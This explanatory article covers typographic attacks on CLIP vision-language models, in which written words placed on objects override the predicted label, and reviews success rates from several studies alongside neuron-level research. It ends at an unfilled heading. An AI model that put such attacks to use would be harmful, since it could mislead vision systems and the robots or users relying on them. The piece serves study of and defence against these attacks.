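# Multimodal neurons and text-reading attention heads in CLIP: why a written label can change what the model sees

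## How CLIP labels a picture, and how a written word can change the label

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) is a family of models that match pictures with text. OpenAI released the first of them in 2021, and people have since used them to sort photographs, search image collections and let larger AI systems take in pictures. In a well-known example, a CLIP model picks a label for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple from a list of possible labels. It picks "Granny Smith" for the plain apple, but "iPod" if someone sticks a handwritten note with that word on it.

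OpenAI published photographs of the apple with and without the note in March 2021. AutoGluon's *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for a machine-learning library, runs them through a released CLIP model with six possible labels: Granny Smith, iPod, library, pizza, toaster and dough. The model assigned the bare apple 99.85% for Granny Smith and 0.13% for iPod. With the note on the apple, Granny Smith fell to 2.4% and iPod rose to 97.6%.

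The problem persists after the 2021 models because many newer systems contain a CLIP image encoder. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, list the vision-language models LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL as examples. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, placed printed stickers in a simulated home, and a robot that relied on CLIP sometimes fetched and delivered the wrong object.

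### Two encoders and one shared space

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

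Training is what makes pictures and phrases comparable. OpenAI gathered 400 million pictures from the web together with the text that accompanied them. At each training step the model receives a batch of these pairs and computes the cosine between every picture and every caption in the batch. The training procedure then adjusts both encoders so that each picture ends up closer to its own caption than to the captions of the other pictures. For picture *i* the quantity to raise is

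e^(s·cos(i, i)) / Σⱼ e^(s·cos(i, j)),

where *j* runs over all the captions in the batch, and a matching term does the same for each caption over all the pictures. The number *s*, the logit scale, controls how sharply small differences in cosine count. The model learns it along with everything else, and in the released models it is about 100.

CLIP can learn to use any feature of a picture that helps single out its caption, because this procedure isn't specific to objects. Words in the picture can help as much as shapes do. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read.

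Text enters CLIP by two routes. Captions and labels go through the text encoder as typed characters. A word on a note or a shop sign is part of the photograph, so it reaches the image encoder as pixels. When researchers say that CLIP reads, they mean that the image embedding changes with the meaning of a word in the picture.

After training, CLIP can classify pictures. The user types a list of labels, usually inside a template such as "a photo of a {class}", and the text encoder embeds each one. CLIP outputs the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on those labels. According to AutoGluon, CLIP's accuracy is 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, an earlier network, reached about the same accuracy after training on ImageNet's own 1.28 million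 labelled examples.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, though they are of a realistic size. Suppose the embedding of an apple photograph has a cosine of 0.25 with the label "apple" and 0.23 with the label "iPod", and that these are the only two labels. To turn cosines into percentages, CLIP multiplies them by the logit scale and applies the same formula as in training:

p(apple) = e^25 / (e^25 + e^23) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 88%.

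When someone adds the note, the cosine with "apple" falls to 0.24 and the cosine with "iPod" rises to 0.27. The "iPod" cosine is now higher by 0.03, so p(iPod) = 1 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 95%.

In this example, the apple label's cosine fell by only 0.01, and the label flipped because a competing label's cosine rose by 0.04. Only the gap between the two cosines matters, so the image embedding's movement matters only along the difference between the two text embeddings. If those two embeddings have a cosine of 0.75 with each other (again an invented figure), the image embedding could produce the whole change in the gap by turning about four degrees.

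The scores for the real apple moved further. In AutoGluon's figures, the odds went from about 800 to 1 for Granny Smith to about 40 to 1 for iPod. With a logit scale of 100, a gap of 0.067 in favour of the apple became a gap of 0.037 in favour of the iPod, a swing of roughly 0.10.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, warned against concluding that CLIP takes the apple for an iPod in his Alignment Newsletter, soon after the photographs appeared. His point seems sound, because the model has to complete a caption with one name from a fixed list, and the list has no entry for an apple with a piece of paper on it. Shah later passed on demonstrations that better-worded labels make the error much less common. New wording changes the text embeddings but not the image embedding, so if better wording brings back the label "apple", the image embedding already contained the information that the picture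 shows an apple.

### Inside the image encoder

Most of the evidence about the error comes from inside the image encoder, and CLIP's image encoders come in two designs.

One type of image encoder used in CLIP is the ResNet, a convolutional network. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a map with one number per image position, which is high where the filter's pattern is present. In a ResNet, a neuron is one filter channel, and its activation is this map. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in the last layers to objects or whole themes.

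The last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNets has a map of activations for every neuron, but the comparison with text needs a single vector. The network converts the maps into a vector by attention pooling. It averages the activations over all positions, weights each position by comparing it with that average, and takes the weighted sum. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that if all positions looked alike, this step would be linear apart from a constant. A label's score would then be, up to a scaling factor, a weighted sum of the last-layer activations, with weights set by the label's text embedding. They admit that the approximation is "somewhat extreme", but it explains why they thought single neurons worth studying. A neuron with a large weight for "iPod" raises that label's score whenever it is active, whether a picture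 of the device or the written name activated it.

The other design, which most later studies use, is the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares. In ViT-L/14 each square is 14 pixels wide, so a picture with 224 pixels on each side gives 256 squares. The model turns each square into a vector called a patch token. It adds one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every picture and collects information as it passes through the model. At the end, the model discards the patch tokens and projects the class token into the shared space to produce the image embedding.

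Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, set out the arithmetic. Each layer has an attention step and then a step through a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each step adds its output to what is already there:

Ẑ = Z + attention(Z), then Z′ = Ẑ + MLP(Ẑ).

The running total Z is called the residual stream. Each step only adds to it, so the final class token is its starting value plus everything the attention and MLP steps added. Apart from a normalisation step, which needs separate treatment, the image embedding is a sum of the same contributions. We can therefore work out how much of the embedding came from a given layer or part of a layer.

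The smaller parts that matter most for written words are the attention heads. Every attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, 16 of them in ViT-L/14. A head does two things at once:

- It computes weights. For a receiving token *i* it scores every token *j* by how well a "query" vector from *i* matches a "key" vector from *j*, and converts the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1.
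- It copies. Each token *j* supplies a "value" vector vⱼ holding selected information, and the head writes the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ into token *i*.

A head that carries the word "iPod" to the class token must put weight on the patches where the writing is, and its value vectors must contain information about the word. Heavy weight on those patches is therefore not enough to show that a head carries the word.

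The MLP processes each token separately, so information about a written word can move from the patch tokens to the class token only through attention heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls the head a bottleneck for this reason, and much recent work looks for the error there. CLIP's ResNets have no such heads in their convolutional layers. Findings about neurons in the ResNets and heads in the transformers therefore describe different networks that make the same mistake, and the details may not carry over from one to the other.

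A linear probe, which works on either design, is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test what they contain. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, write it as ŷ = wᵀh + b, where h is the class token at some layer and w and b are learned. They overlaid wrong class names on photographs and trained two probes at every layer, one to recover the object and the other to recover the word. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in an easily usable form, but not whether the model's own label depends on it.

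### What counts as a typographic attack

A typographic attack adds written words to a scene or picture so that a model names the word instead of the object. The name comes from OpenAI, whose announcement said the method needs only pen and paper. The attacker can label the object before taking the photograph or paste the word into the image file afterwards. An attack can also partly succeed, when the model's label is neither the correct one nor the written word. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) therefore separately counts "targeted" successes, in which the top label is the written word.

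The best-known of the older ways to fool an image classifier is to add noise too faint for a person to see. A program calculates how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen wrong label, changes all the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this until the label changes. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort tried both noise and written labels on CLIP, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Pasting on a sticker with a handwritten class name typically changed CLIP's label to that class. Adding invisible noise on top of the sticker then changed the label to a third class, and a new sticker could make it match the written word again.

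Fort also pasted the correct name onto each of the 10,000 test pictures, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. This suggests that CLIP uses the word as evidence about the label, rather than the sticker simply damaging the picture as noise might. However, noise changed CLIP's labels for these pictures just as easily as for pictures without the added names.

Adversarial patches are more similar, since they too are stickers that work in the physical world. BBC News' *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech* describes a colourful pattern that Google researchers computed from photographs of toasters. When the pattern was placed next to a banana, many networks classified the image as a toaster. By contrast, anyone who can write can make the note on the apple, without a computer or access to the model. Goh and colleagues call typographic attacks both weaker and stronger than patches,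 weaker because they expected them to work only on models with neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name, and stronger because even a six-year-old could carry one out on those models.

### The kinds of evidence

The relevant difference between the two apple photographs is the note, so comparing them gives some evidence that the note caused the label to change. The comparison doesn't show how CLIP gets from the pixels to the label. Researchers have studied that process with several methods, each of which addresses a different question.

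| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Add words to many pictures and count the resulting labels | How often does the word override the object, and when? |
| Recordings from single neurons | Find the photographs, drawings and words that activate one neuron | Does the same unit respond to a thing and to its name? |
| Studies of training data | Check how often captions repeat words in the picture, and train on altered data | Why does CLIP learn to read at all? |
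| Linear readouts | Train probes and other linear maps on internal vectors | Are the object and the word both present, and can they be separated? |
| Decomposition into heads | Split the embedding into each head's contribution and describe it with text | Which heads write word-related content straight into the embedding? |
| Tracing neurons and learned features | Follow one unit, or one learned direction, to the output | Which small parts push the label towards the word? |
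| Ablation | Replace a part's output with zero or with its average over many images | Does the error shrink without that part, and what else does the model lose? |

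## Behavioural tests: how often written words override objects

Two photographs of an apple show that a note can change CLIP's label. To measure how often this happens, researchers add words to many pictures and count the labels CLIP gives them. Goh and colleagues published the first such count in 2021, for RN50-x4, a mid-sized CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder.

### The first count

The test used 1,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, each with a short text printed on it eight times, in the same font and at the same eight arbitrarily chosen places. The results below come from linear probes that sort CLIP's image features into ImageNet's categories, not from zero-shot classification. An attack counted as a success if the target category ranked first for the picture with the text but not for the picture without it.

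| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Without any added text, the model labelled 74.2% of the pictures correctly.

The article also reports a 97% success rate for the most successful attacks, higher than the 95.4% for "trash", without specifying the setting. Chelsea Voss, who ran these tests, tried both linear probes and zero-shot classification, so the 97% may be a zero-shot result, but this is a guess. The 95.4% is safer to quote because its definition is clear.

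All of these rates are for words the team chose because they worked, and most words would presumably do worse. The team found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that respond to particular text, and "shark" by searching ImageNet's category names for short ones that made effective attacks. Eight copies of a word also make a strong attack. In one example, the model's top label for a photograph of a chihuahua was the correct breed, at only 17.5%. With "pizza" printed across the picture eight times, the model gave pizza 83.7%.

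"Meow" has no spelling in common with "Siamese cat", so the model can't simply be matching letters. The printed word moves the image features towards something related to its meaning. Since a linear probe doesn't use the text encoder, the error must already be present in the image encoder's output. The count of 954 waste containers doesn't show where in the encoder the error arises, because one neuron or several thousand could produce the same result.

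### A colour-naming test

People make a related error in the Stroop test, which dates from 1935 and involves naming the ink colour of a printed colour word. If the word "green" is in red ink, people are slower and make more mistakes than if the word and the ink match. Goh and colleagues tested CLIP on such pictures, using zero-shot classification to choose the ink colour. They report a very high error rate but give no figure.

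The comparison with the Stroop effect holds in that a written word interferes with a judgement about something else in the picture. Goh and colleagues point out that, unlike CLIP, people can slow down when the task is hard. A difference that may matter more is that an experimenter tells people to ignore the word, whereas CLIP only receives a list of colour names. A picture of the word "green" in red ink is a reasonable match for either "green" or "red", so some of CLIP's errors may come from an unclear question. An unclear question can't explain why people slow down, since they know what the task is.

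### Photographs of objects with notes on them

Later studies mostly use photographs of real notes and report two measures. Object accuracy is the share of attacked images for which the model still names the real object. The text confusion rate is the share for which it names the written word. If the model can choose only between those two labels, the rates add up to 100%. With a longer list of labels, any remainder is the share of images that the model gave a different label.

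The smallest sets date from 2022. For *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau collected 180 images of 20 objects with 8 attack words, and CLIP named the true object in 49.4% of them. For *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues took 110 photographs of objects with notes on them. In one, a cat has a pink note that reads "dog", and CLIP's ViT-L/14 labels the cat as a dog. Other researchers call this set PAINT, after the repair method it was meant to test.

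Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, considered these two sets too small even when combined, so they made a third, RTA-100, with 1,000 images in 100 categories. They tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on all three, using every object name and written word in a set as possible labels. The model chose the correct object label for 43.3% of images in the Disentangling set, 50.0% in PAINT and 47.2% in RTA-100.

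Published descriptions of these sets differ. Azuma and Matsui count 171 images and 19 categories in the Disentangling set. Both this count and the figure of 180 images for 20 objects give nine images per object, so a single missing object would explain the difference. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on training-free concept localization, describe RTA-100 as a mixture of real and synthetic images from a dozen other collections. Azuma and Matsui present it as a set of real-world attacks, and they used ten ordinary image collections for a separate test with printed words. Liu and colleagues seem to have confused RTA-100 with the images from that test.

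In that separate test, nobody selected the words for their effect. A program printed a wrong class name from the same collection on each picture, at a random place and in a random size and colour. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 39.1% on ImageNet, and from 61.6% to 34.6% on average over the ten collections. These drops are probably a better guide to what an ordinary wrong word does than the 95.4% for "trash", although some of the loss may come from text covering part of the object.

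Azuma and Matsui also tested RegionCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to label separate regions of a picture. Printing a wrong word in every region lowered its score on COCO, a standard dataset for this task, from 65.5 to 25.0, even though it was given the correct outlines of the objects. The extra training that turned CLIP into an object detector had not removed the error.

### SCAM: the same scene with and without the word

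Unlike these sets, *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) shows each scene in a clean, a handwritten and a printed version. Nine people with nine different smartphones photographed objects indoors and outdoors, each next to one sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase written on it by hand. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 different object names and 206 attack words or phrases, including traffic terms such as "no left turn".

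For the clean version, they painted over the writing in the note's own colour. The note stays in the picture, so if the model's label differs between the two versions, the cause must be the writing, not the paper. For the third version, they put the same word back in a digital font, in the colour of the original ink.

The model has to choose between two labels, the object's name and the word on the note. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models this way, along with several chat models. Handwriting lowered object accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and print by 36. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% on the clean photographs to 40.1% on the handwritten ones, and a version that takes larger pictures fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Random guessing would give 50%, so both models chose the written word more often than the object's name.

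Synthetic attacks, which use printed words, seem to fool CLIP models more often than real handwritten ones, although Westerhoff and colleagues call them "just as effective". In their figures for the models with a clean accuracy above 90%, handwriting fooled the average model on 359 photographs and print on 495. Print also worked on 341 of the 359. Experiments with printed words thus seem to be a good guide to which pictures are vulnerable, but they overstate how often a handwritten note succeeds.

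### Which factors matter

Training data strongly affects how often written words override objects. The best evidence comes from ViT-B/16 models that the OpenCLIP project trained for equally long on different selections from CommonPool, a pool of web pictures with captions. Object accuracy on the photographs with handwritten words was 88.7% with no selection, 91.8% when the selection kept captions that overlap with ImageNet's categories, and 71.2% when it kept only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored as a good match. All of these models got about 98% on the clean photographs. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that using a vulnerable model to choose training data appears to pass on its vulnerability.

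They also compare these models with ones trained on the LAION collections, which score about 69%. According to the models' names, the CommonPool models saw one billion pictures during training and the LAION-2B model saw 34 billion, so the difference in scores could come from the amount of training as well as the data.

The amount of training could well matter. The full results include several ViT-B/32 models that were shown only 128 million pictures in training. They score between 88% and 91% on the clean photographs and about the same on the attacked ones. The most likely explanation is that they never learned to read. A high score on SCAM can therefore mean either that a model is good at ignoring the word or that it can't read it.

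Patch size seems to matter too. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are similar networks with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. When trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 scores 74.7% and ViT-B/16 scores 69.2%. With OpenAI's data the gap is much larger, 60.8% against 39.7%. The list includes both sizes for six training sets, and ViT-B/32 does better with all of them except LAION-400M. Perhaps letters are harder to make out in large patches, though nobody has tested that here.

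Westerhoff and colleagues report two differences between architectures:

- OpenAI's vision transformers average 43.6% and its ResNets 35.8%.
- SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP with a different training objective, averages 75.8%, against 69.0% for CLIP models with the same training data.

The SigLIP result is based on two models of each kind. The gap is only one percentage point between the two smaller models (77.7% against 76.7%) but more than twelve between the two larger ones. It would take more pairs to show that the training objective causes the gap.

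The size of the note has a more straightforward effect: the larger its area in the photograph, the lower the average accuracy.

### Does a larger model make fewer errors?

In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues observed that larger CLIP models were more susceptible to typographic attacks, but Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between size and loss of accuracy across 99 models. Patch size may explain part of the earlier observation. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is larger than ViT-B/32, has smaller patches, and is about 20 points less accurate on SCAM. It is also larger than ViT-B/16, but the two have patches of nearly the same size, and both are about 40% accurate.

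More recently, Liu and colleagues measured five OpenCLIP models, all trained on LAION-2B, before applying any defence. They used the three sets of photographs and one of their own, IN-100-Text, for which an image-editing model added wrong class names to 5,000 ImageNet pictures as neon signs, billboards, speech balloons and the like. Each cell of the table gives object accuracy, then the text confusion rate, both in per cent.

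| Image set | ViT-B/16 (smallest) | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-g/14 | ViT-bigG/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 56.3 / 30.8 | 54.6 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 42.0 | 50.3 / 45.8 | 61.0 / 32.5 |
| Disentangling | 52.2 / 44.4 | 51.7 / 47.8 | 46.1 / 53.3 | 58.3 / 41.1 | 48.3 / 51.1 |
| PAINT | 60.2 / 33.0 | 61.2 / 33.0 | 49.5 / 46.6 | 53.4 / 39.8 | 49.5 / 38.8 |
| IN-100-Text | 54.6 / 33.0 | 58.2 / 32.9 | 56.6 / 36.9 | 57.0 / 36.4 | 62.3 / 31.0 |

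On RTA-100, the first four models get steadily worse with size, but the largest has the best object accuracy, 61.0%. Its text confusion rate is slightly higher than that of the smallest model, which more often picks a third label that is neither the object nor the word. On the Disentangling set, ViT-g/14, the worst model on RTA-100, ranks first, and the largest model names the written word more often than the object.

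Much of this disagreement could be noise. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way with 1,000 images, 7 points with 180 and 9 points with 110. The margin for the Disentangling set is probably wider than 7 points, because the set reuses the same 20 objects and 8 words, so a model that reads one of those words well will make the same mistake many times.

The largest model's lead on RTA-100 isn't secure either. Westerhoff and colleagues tested the same five architectures on it, also trained on LAION-2B, but gave them only two labels to choose from. The smallest model came first with 64.2%, and the largest came second with 58.5%.

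IN-100-Text is the largest of these sets, and its scores can be compared with accuracy on ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on clean pictures from 100 ImageNet categories rises with model size, from 74.8% for ViT-B/16 to 85.3% for ViT-bigG/14. Subtracting the attacked scores gives losses of 20, 22, 27, 27 and 23 points, from the smallest model to the largest. These figures are rough, because the clean and attacked pictures come from two separately published 100-category subsets of ImageNet. Still, they suggest that the largest model does best under attack because it recognises more objects to begin with. The written words lower its accuracy slightly more than they lower the smallest model's.

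### How the list of labels affects the score

In all the tests with photographed notes, the written word is one of the possible labels. This favours the attack because, as with the apple, no label describes an object with a note beside it. The percentages therefore only show which of the available labels fits best.

Cutting the list to two labels, the object and the written word, leaves the written word as the only possible mistake. If nothing else changes, object accuracy can only rise or stay the same. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui found 47.2% accuracy with the long list, and Westerhoff and colleagues found 51.4% with two labels. The small difference suggests that when this model gets the object wrong, it nearly always picks the word on the note.

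Other details of the set-up matter about as much. ViT-bigG/14 scored 61.0% on RTA-100 in Liu and colleagues' test and 58.5% in the two-label test, even though the shorter list of labels should have made the task easier. One possible reason is the phrasing of the labels. Westerhoff and colleagues averaged each label over 32 templates, while Azuma and Matsui, for example, used only "a photo of a {class}". Differences of a few points between studies are hard to interpret, even for the same kind of model on the same photographs.

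Someone who uses CLIP to sort pictures may have a list of labels that doesn't include the word on the note. The text confusion rate is then zero by definition, but the word can still change the label CLIP chooses. ImageNet has no "meow" category, but printing that word made Goh and colleagues' classifier label nearly half of the pictures as Siamese cats.

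## Recordings from single neurons that respond to things and to their names

The written word "meow" can make CLIP label a photograph as a Siamese cat, so the word and the animal must have a similar effect somewhere in the image encoder. Goh and colleagues found single neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, and suspected that these neurons make the error possible. They compared them to neurons recorded in the human brain.

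### One cell for an actress and her name

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy that drugs don't control, to find where the seizures start. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used such electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, while eight patients looked at pictures on a laptop.

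Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, objects and buildings, six times each. The team identified the pictures that made a cell fire, and soon afterwards showed the patient three to eight different views of those subjects. A response counted only if it was more than five standard deviations above the cell's average firing at rest.

One unit in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people in that costume. It also responded to the written name "Halle Berry". The letters look nothing like her face, so the response can't depend on a shared visual feature.

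The team recorded 993 units, each a single cell or a small group of cells that the electrode couldn't tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. Only 8 responded to pictures of a subject and to its written name but to no other name, although 18 of the 21 sessions included names.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that the brain has one cell for each person. Some units responded to two people, and a half-hour session can test only a tiny part of what a cell might respond to. They also argued that if a cell fires for one of so few pictures, it probably responds to other things too.

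These cells don't always respond the same way to a person's face and name. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) showed each picture and name 30 times, enough to compare individual responses. When a cell responded to two pictures of the same person, the strength of the response differed significantly in 20% of cases, compared with 35% for a picture and a written name. The timing differed in 8% of picture pairs and 44% of picture-name pairs, and responses to names generally came later.

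### The Spider-Man neuron

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found a similar unit in CLIP while looking through the pictures that most activated each neuron. It is neuron 244 in the final convolutional layer of RN50-x4, just before attention pooling. Goh and colleagues compared it with the Halle Berry cell and with a face detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier.

| What the picture contains | Human "Halle Berry" cell | CLIP neuron 244 | Inception v1 neuron 483 |
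|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, in and out of costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | People's faces in general |
| Drawings | Sketches of Halle Berry | Spider-Man comics and spider-themed icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and some others | No significant response |

The comparison with Inception v1 is only an illustration. Neuron 483 detects faces in general, so it wouldn't be expected to respond to any particular name, and one neuron can't show that the whole network lacks multimodal neurons. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may have undiscovered multimodal neurons.

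Researchers found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined. They hand-sorted a selection of these neurons from four models into families, such as people, emotions, regions of the world, brands and holidays. One neuron, for example, activates for the colour yellow and for the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

### How to find out what activates a neuron

Goh and colleagues combined several methods, because each one gives an incomplete picture.

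The simplest method is to run a large collection of pictures through the model and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. These pictures are real, but they show only what triggers the neuron's strongest responses, and its ordinary activations may come from something else.

Feature visualization produces an artificial picture instead. A program repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way raises the neuron's activation. For a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, the result is often a jumble of them or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the process towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They trained a linear probe on the model's lower layers to recognise the theme, and then had the program maximise

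f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the lower layers' output for picture x, f turns that output into the neuron's activation, w holds the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The added term favors lower-layer activity that both fits the theme and raises the neuron's activation. The method can produce a face, a building and a piece of text from the same neuron. However, a text-like result is weak evidence that a neuron responds to text, because the method favors pictures that look like text.

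A more direct test of reading is to render English words as black text on a white background and record how strongly each image activates the neuron. The images contain no objects, so any difference in activation between words must come from the letters.

In the most careful method, Goh and colleagues divided a neuron's whole range of activations into equal steps, took a fixed number of pictures from each, and had a person sort them into categories without seeing how strongly each picture activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata, who made the resulting plots, labelled more than 1,500 pictures.

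About 650 of the labelled pictures were for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the pictures that activated it beyond 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. The neuron also responds, less strongly, to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

The 90% figure is the share of strongly activating pictures that have to do with Trump. It doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses, because most pictures give activations close to zero and the missed ones would be hidden among them. As a partial check, the team searched the web for photographs of eleven well-known people giving speeches, compared the neuron's activations for each person, and found that they were highest for Trump.

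The labelling gave a different result for a neuron whose strongest word is "Ghana". Its highest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols. The much more common medium activations seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity, which the top pictures alone would not have shown.

Some neurons respond more strongly to words than to pictures. One responds most to words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy", and more weakly to sad or stressed faces.

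### How many neurons have a clear subject?

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable, meaning they could name what each neuron responds to. Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is 64% to 88%.

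An interpretable neuron doesn't have to respond to words, so the 76% isn't a count of multimodal neurons. According to Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), Goh said that a majority of CLIP's neurons show signs of multimodality, but the article in which he and his colleagues reported the neurons doesn't include such a count. For geography, the article reports that the five words with the highest activation were all geographic for 64 neurons in RN50-x4, or 2.5% of the layer. The team estimates that region neurons make up about 4% of the layer, or up to 8% with a looser definition.

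These judgements came from the people who discovered the neurons, but outsiders have also tested units in CLIP. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had crowd workers test units in nine models, including a CLIP ResNet-50. The workers saw pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then tried to pick which of two new pictures activates it more. They got about 80% right for every model when the examples were real pictures, compared with 50% for guessing, and fewer right when the examples were feature visualizations.

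CLIP's units were therefore no easier to understand than those of older networks. Accuracy also fell sharply when the two new pictures activated the unit less extremely. But Zimmermann and colleagues picked units at random from many layers and used ImageNet photographs, so their test is weak evidence about how last-layer units respond to written words. The 80% is the share of correct answers, not of interpretable neurons, so it isn't comparable to the 76%.

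*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a less favourable result for vision transformers. Sparse autoencoder features from CLIP and three other large general-purpose models were less interpretable than those from ordinary classifiers of the same size. The study's 377 participants either predicted where a feature would be active in a new picture or described what it stands for. CLIP's last convolutional layer may be unusually easy to interpret, or the published galleries may mostly show its clearest examples.

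### Reading by meaning and by spelling

A picture of a word activates many neurons, and together these activations can serve as an embedding of the word. Goh and colleagues ran pictures of 10,000 English words through the image encoder, subtracted the average from each word's activations, and looked for each word's nearest neighbours.

The neighbours of "Jesus" include "Christ", "God" and "Bible", and those of "xbox" include "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". None of these pairs look alike, so the image encoder's activations must depend on what the words mean. They also depend on spelling. The neighbours of "France" include "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which is "Paris" with two letters swapped, and those of "xbox" include "Lightbox".

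Before the average is subtracted, the embeddings of "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine of about 0.98, because both pictures show black letters on a white background. After subtraction, the cosine for a similar pair of words, "Terrorist" and "Muslims", is 0.52, which is still high, and Goh and colleagues treat it as a sign of bias. Most of what two pictures of words have in common is therefore that they are pictures of words, and the meaning is in the smaller part that remains.

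Some neurons seem to respond to spelling alone. One responds to words ending in "-ing", and its activation depends roughly on how many letters would have to change to produce that ending. It still responds if the text is rotated or resized. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help with words the model can't fully read. They also interfere with word arithmetic. Subtracting "Man" from the embedding of "King" and adding "Woman" can give "Queen", as in language models, but only in some cases and only after removing the spelling neurons. Liu and colleagues also found neurons in vision transformers that respond to the shapes of text rather than to its meaning.

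CLIP seems to understand written words only in the Latin alphabet. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and even the Indonesian "Selamat", although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English. Goh and colleagues found no case in which the model understood a word in another script. Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing activates the neurons for the corresponding region, apparently regardless of what the text says. A note in Arabic on an apple might therefore push the embedding towards the Middle East but probably not towards "iPod".

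Spelling may also explain why some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" because the written names look similar and each neuron also responds to other things related to those names. They suggest that the model may have failed to distinguish the words early in training and never fully separated them, or that sharing a neuron saves space. They admit that the overlaps could also be coincidences, given how many neurons and words there are. If they aren't, a string could activate a neuron by resembling a word the neuron responds to, and so raise the score of a label with an unrelated meaning.

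Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, also looked for reading in earlier layers. They made 495,000 pictures of colour words, each written in a colour other than the one it names, on a background of a third colour. In a version with white backgrounds, CLIP chose the colour the word named for 81% of pictures and the ink colour for 17%. Goh and colleagues had reported this Stroop-like error without giving a figure for it.

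They then sorted the neurons by what activated them. Some respond to a colour, some to any written word, and some to one colour word in any ink. A smaller group, the multimodal colour neurons, responds to a colour as ink, as background and as a word. Neurons for particular colour words become more common in deeper layers, but some multimodal colour neurons are in fairly early ones. Since the word "red" never appeared in red ink or on a red background, a neuron's response to it can't be a response to the colour itself.

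Arias and colleagues also suggest that CLIP lost some colour-selective neurons when it learned to read, after initial training on ImageNet. This can't be right, because OpenAI didn't train CLIP on ImageNet first. The researchers' sorting of the neurons doesn't depend on this suggestion.

### From a neuron to an attack

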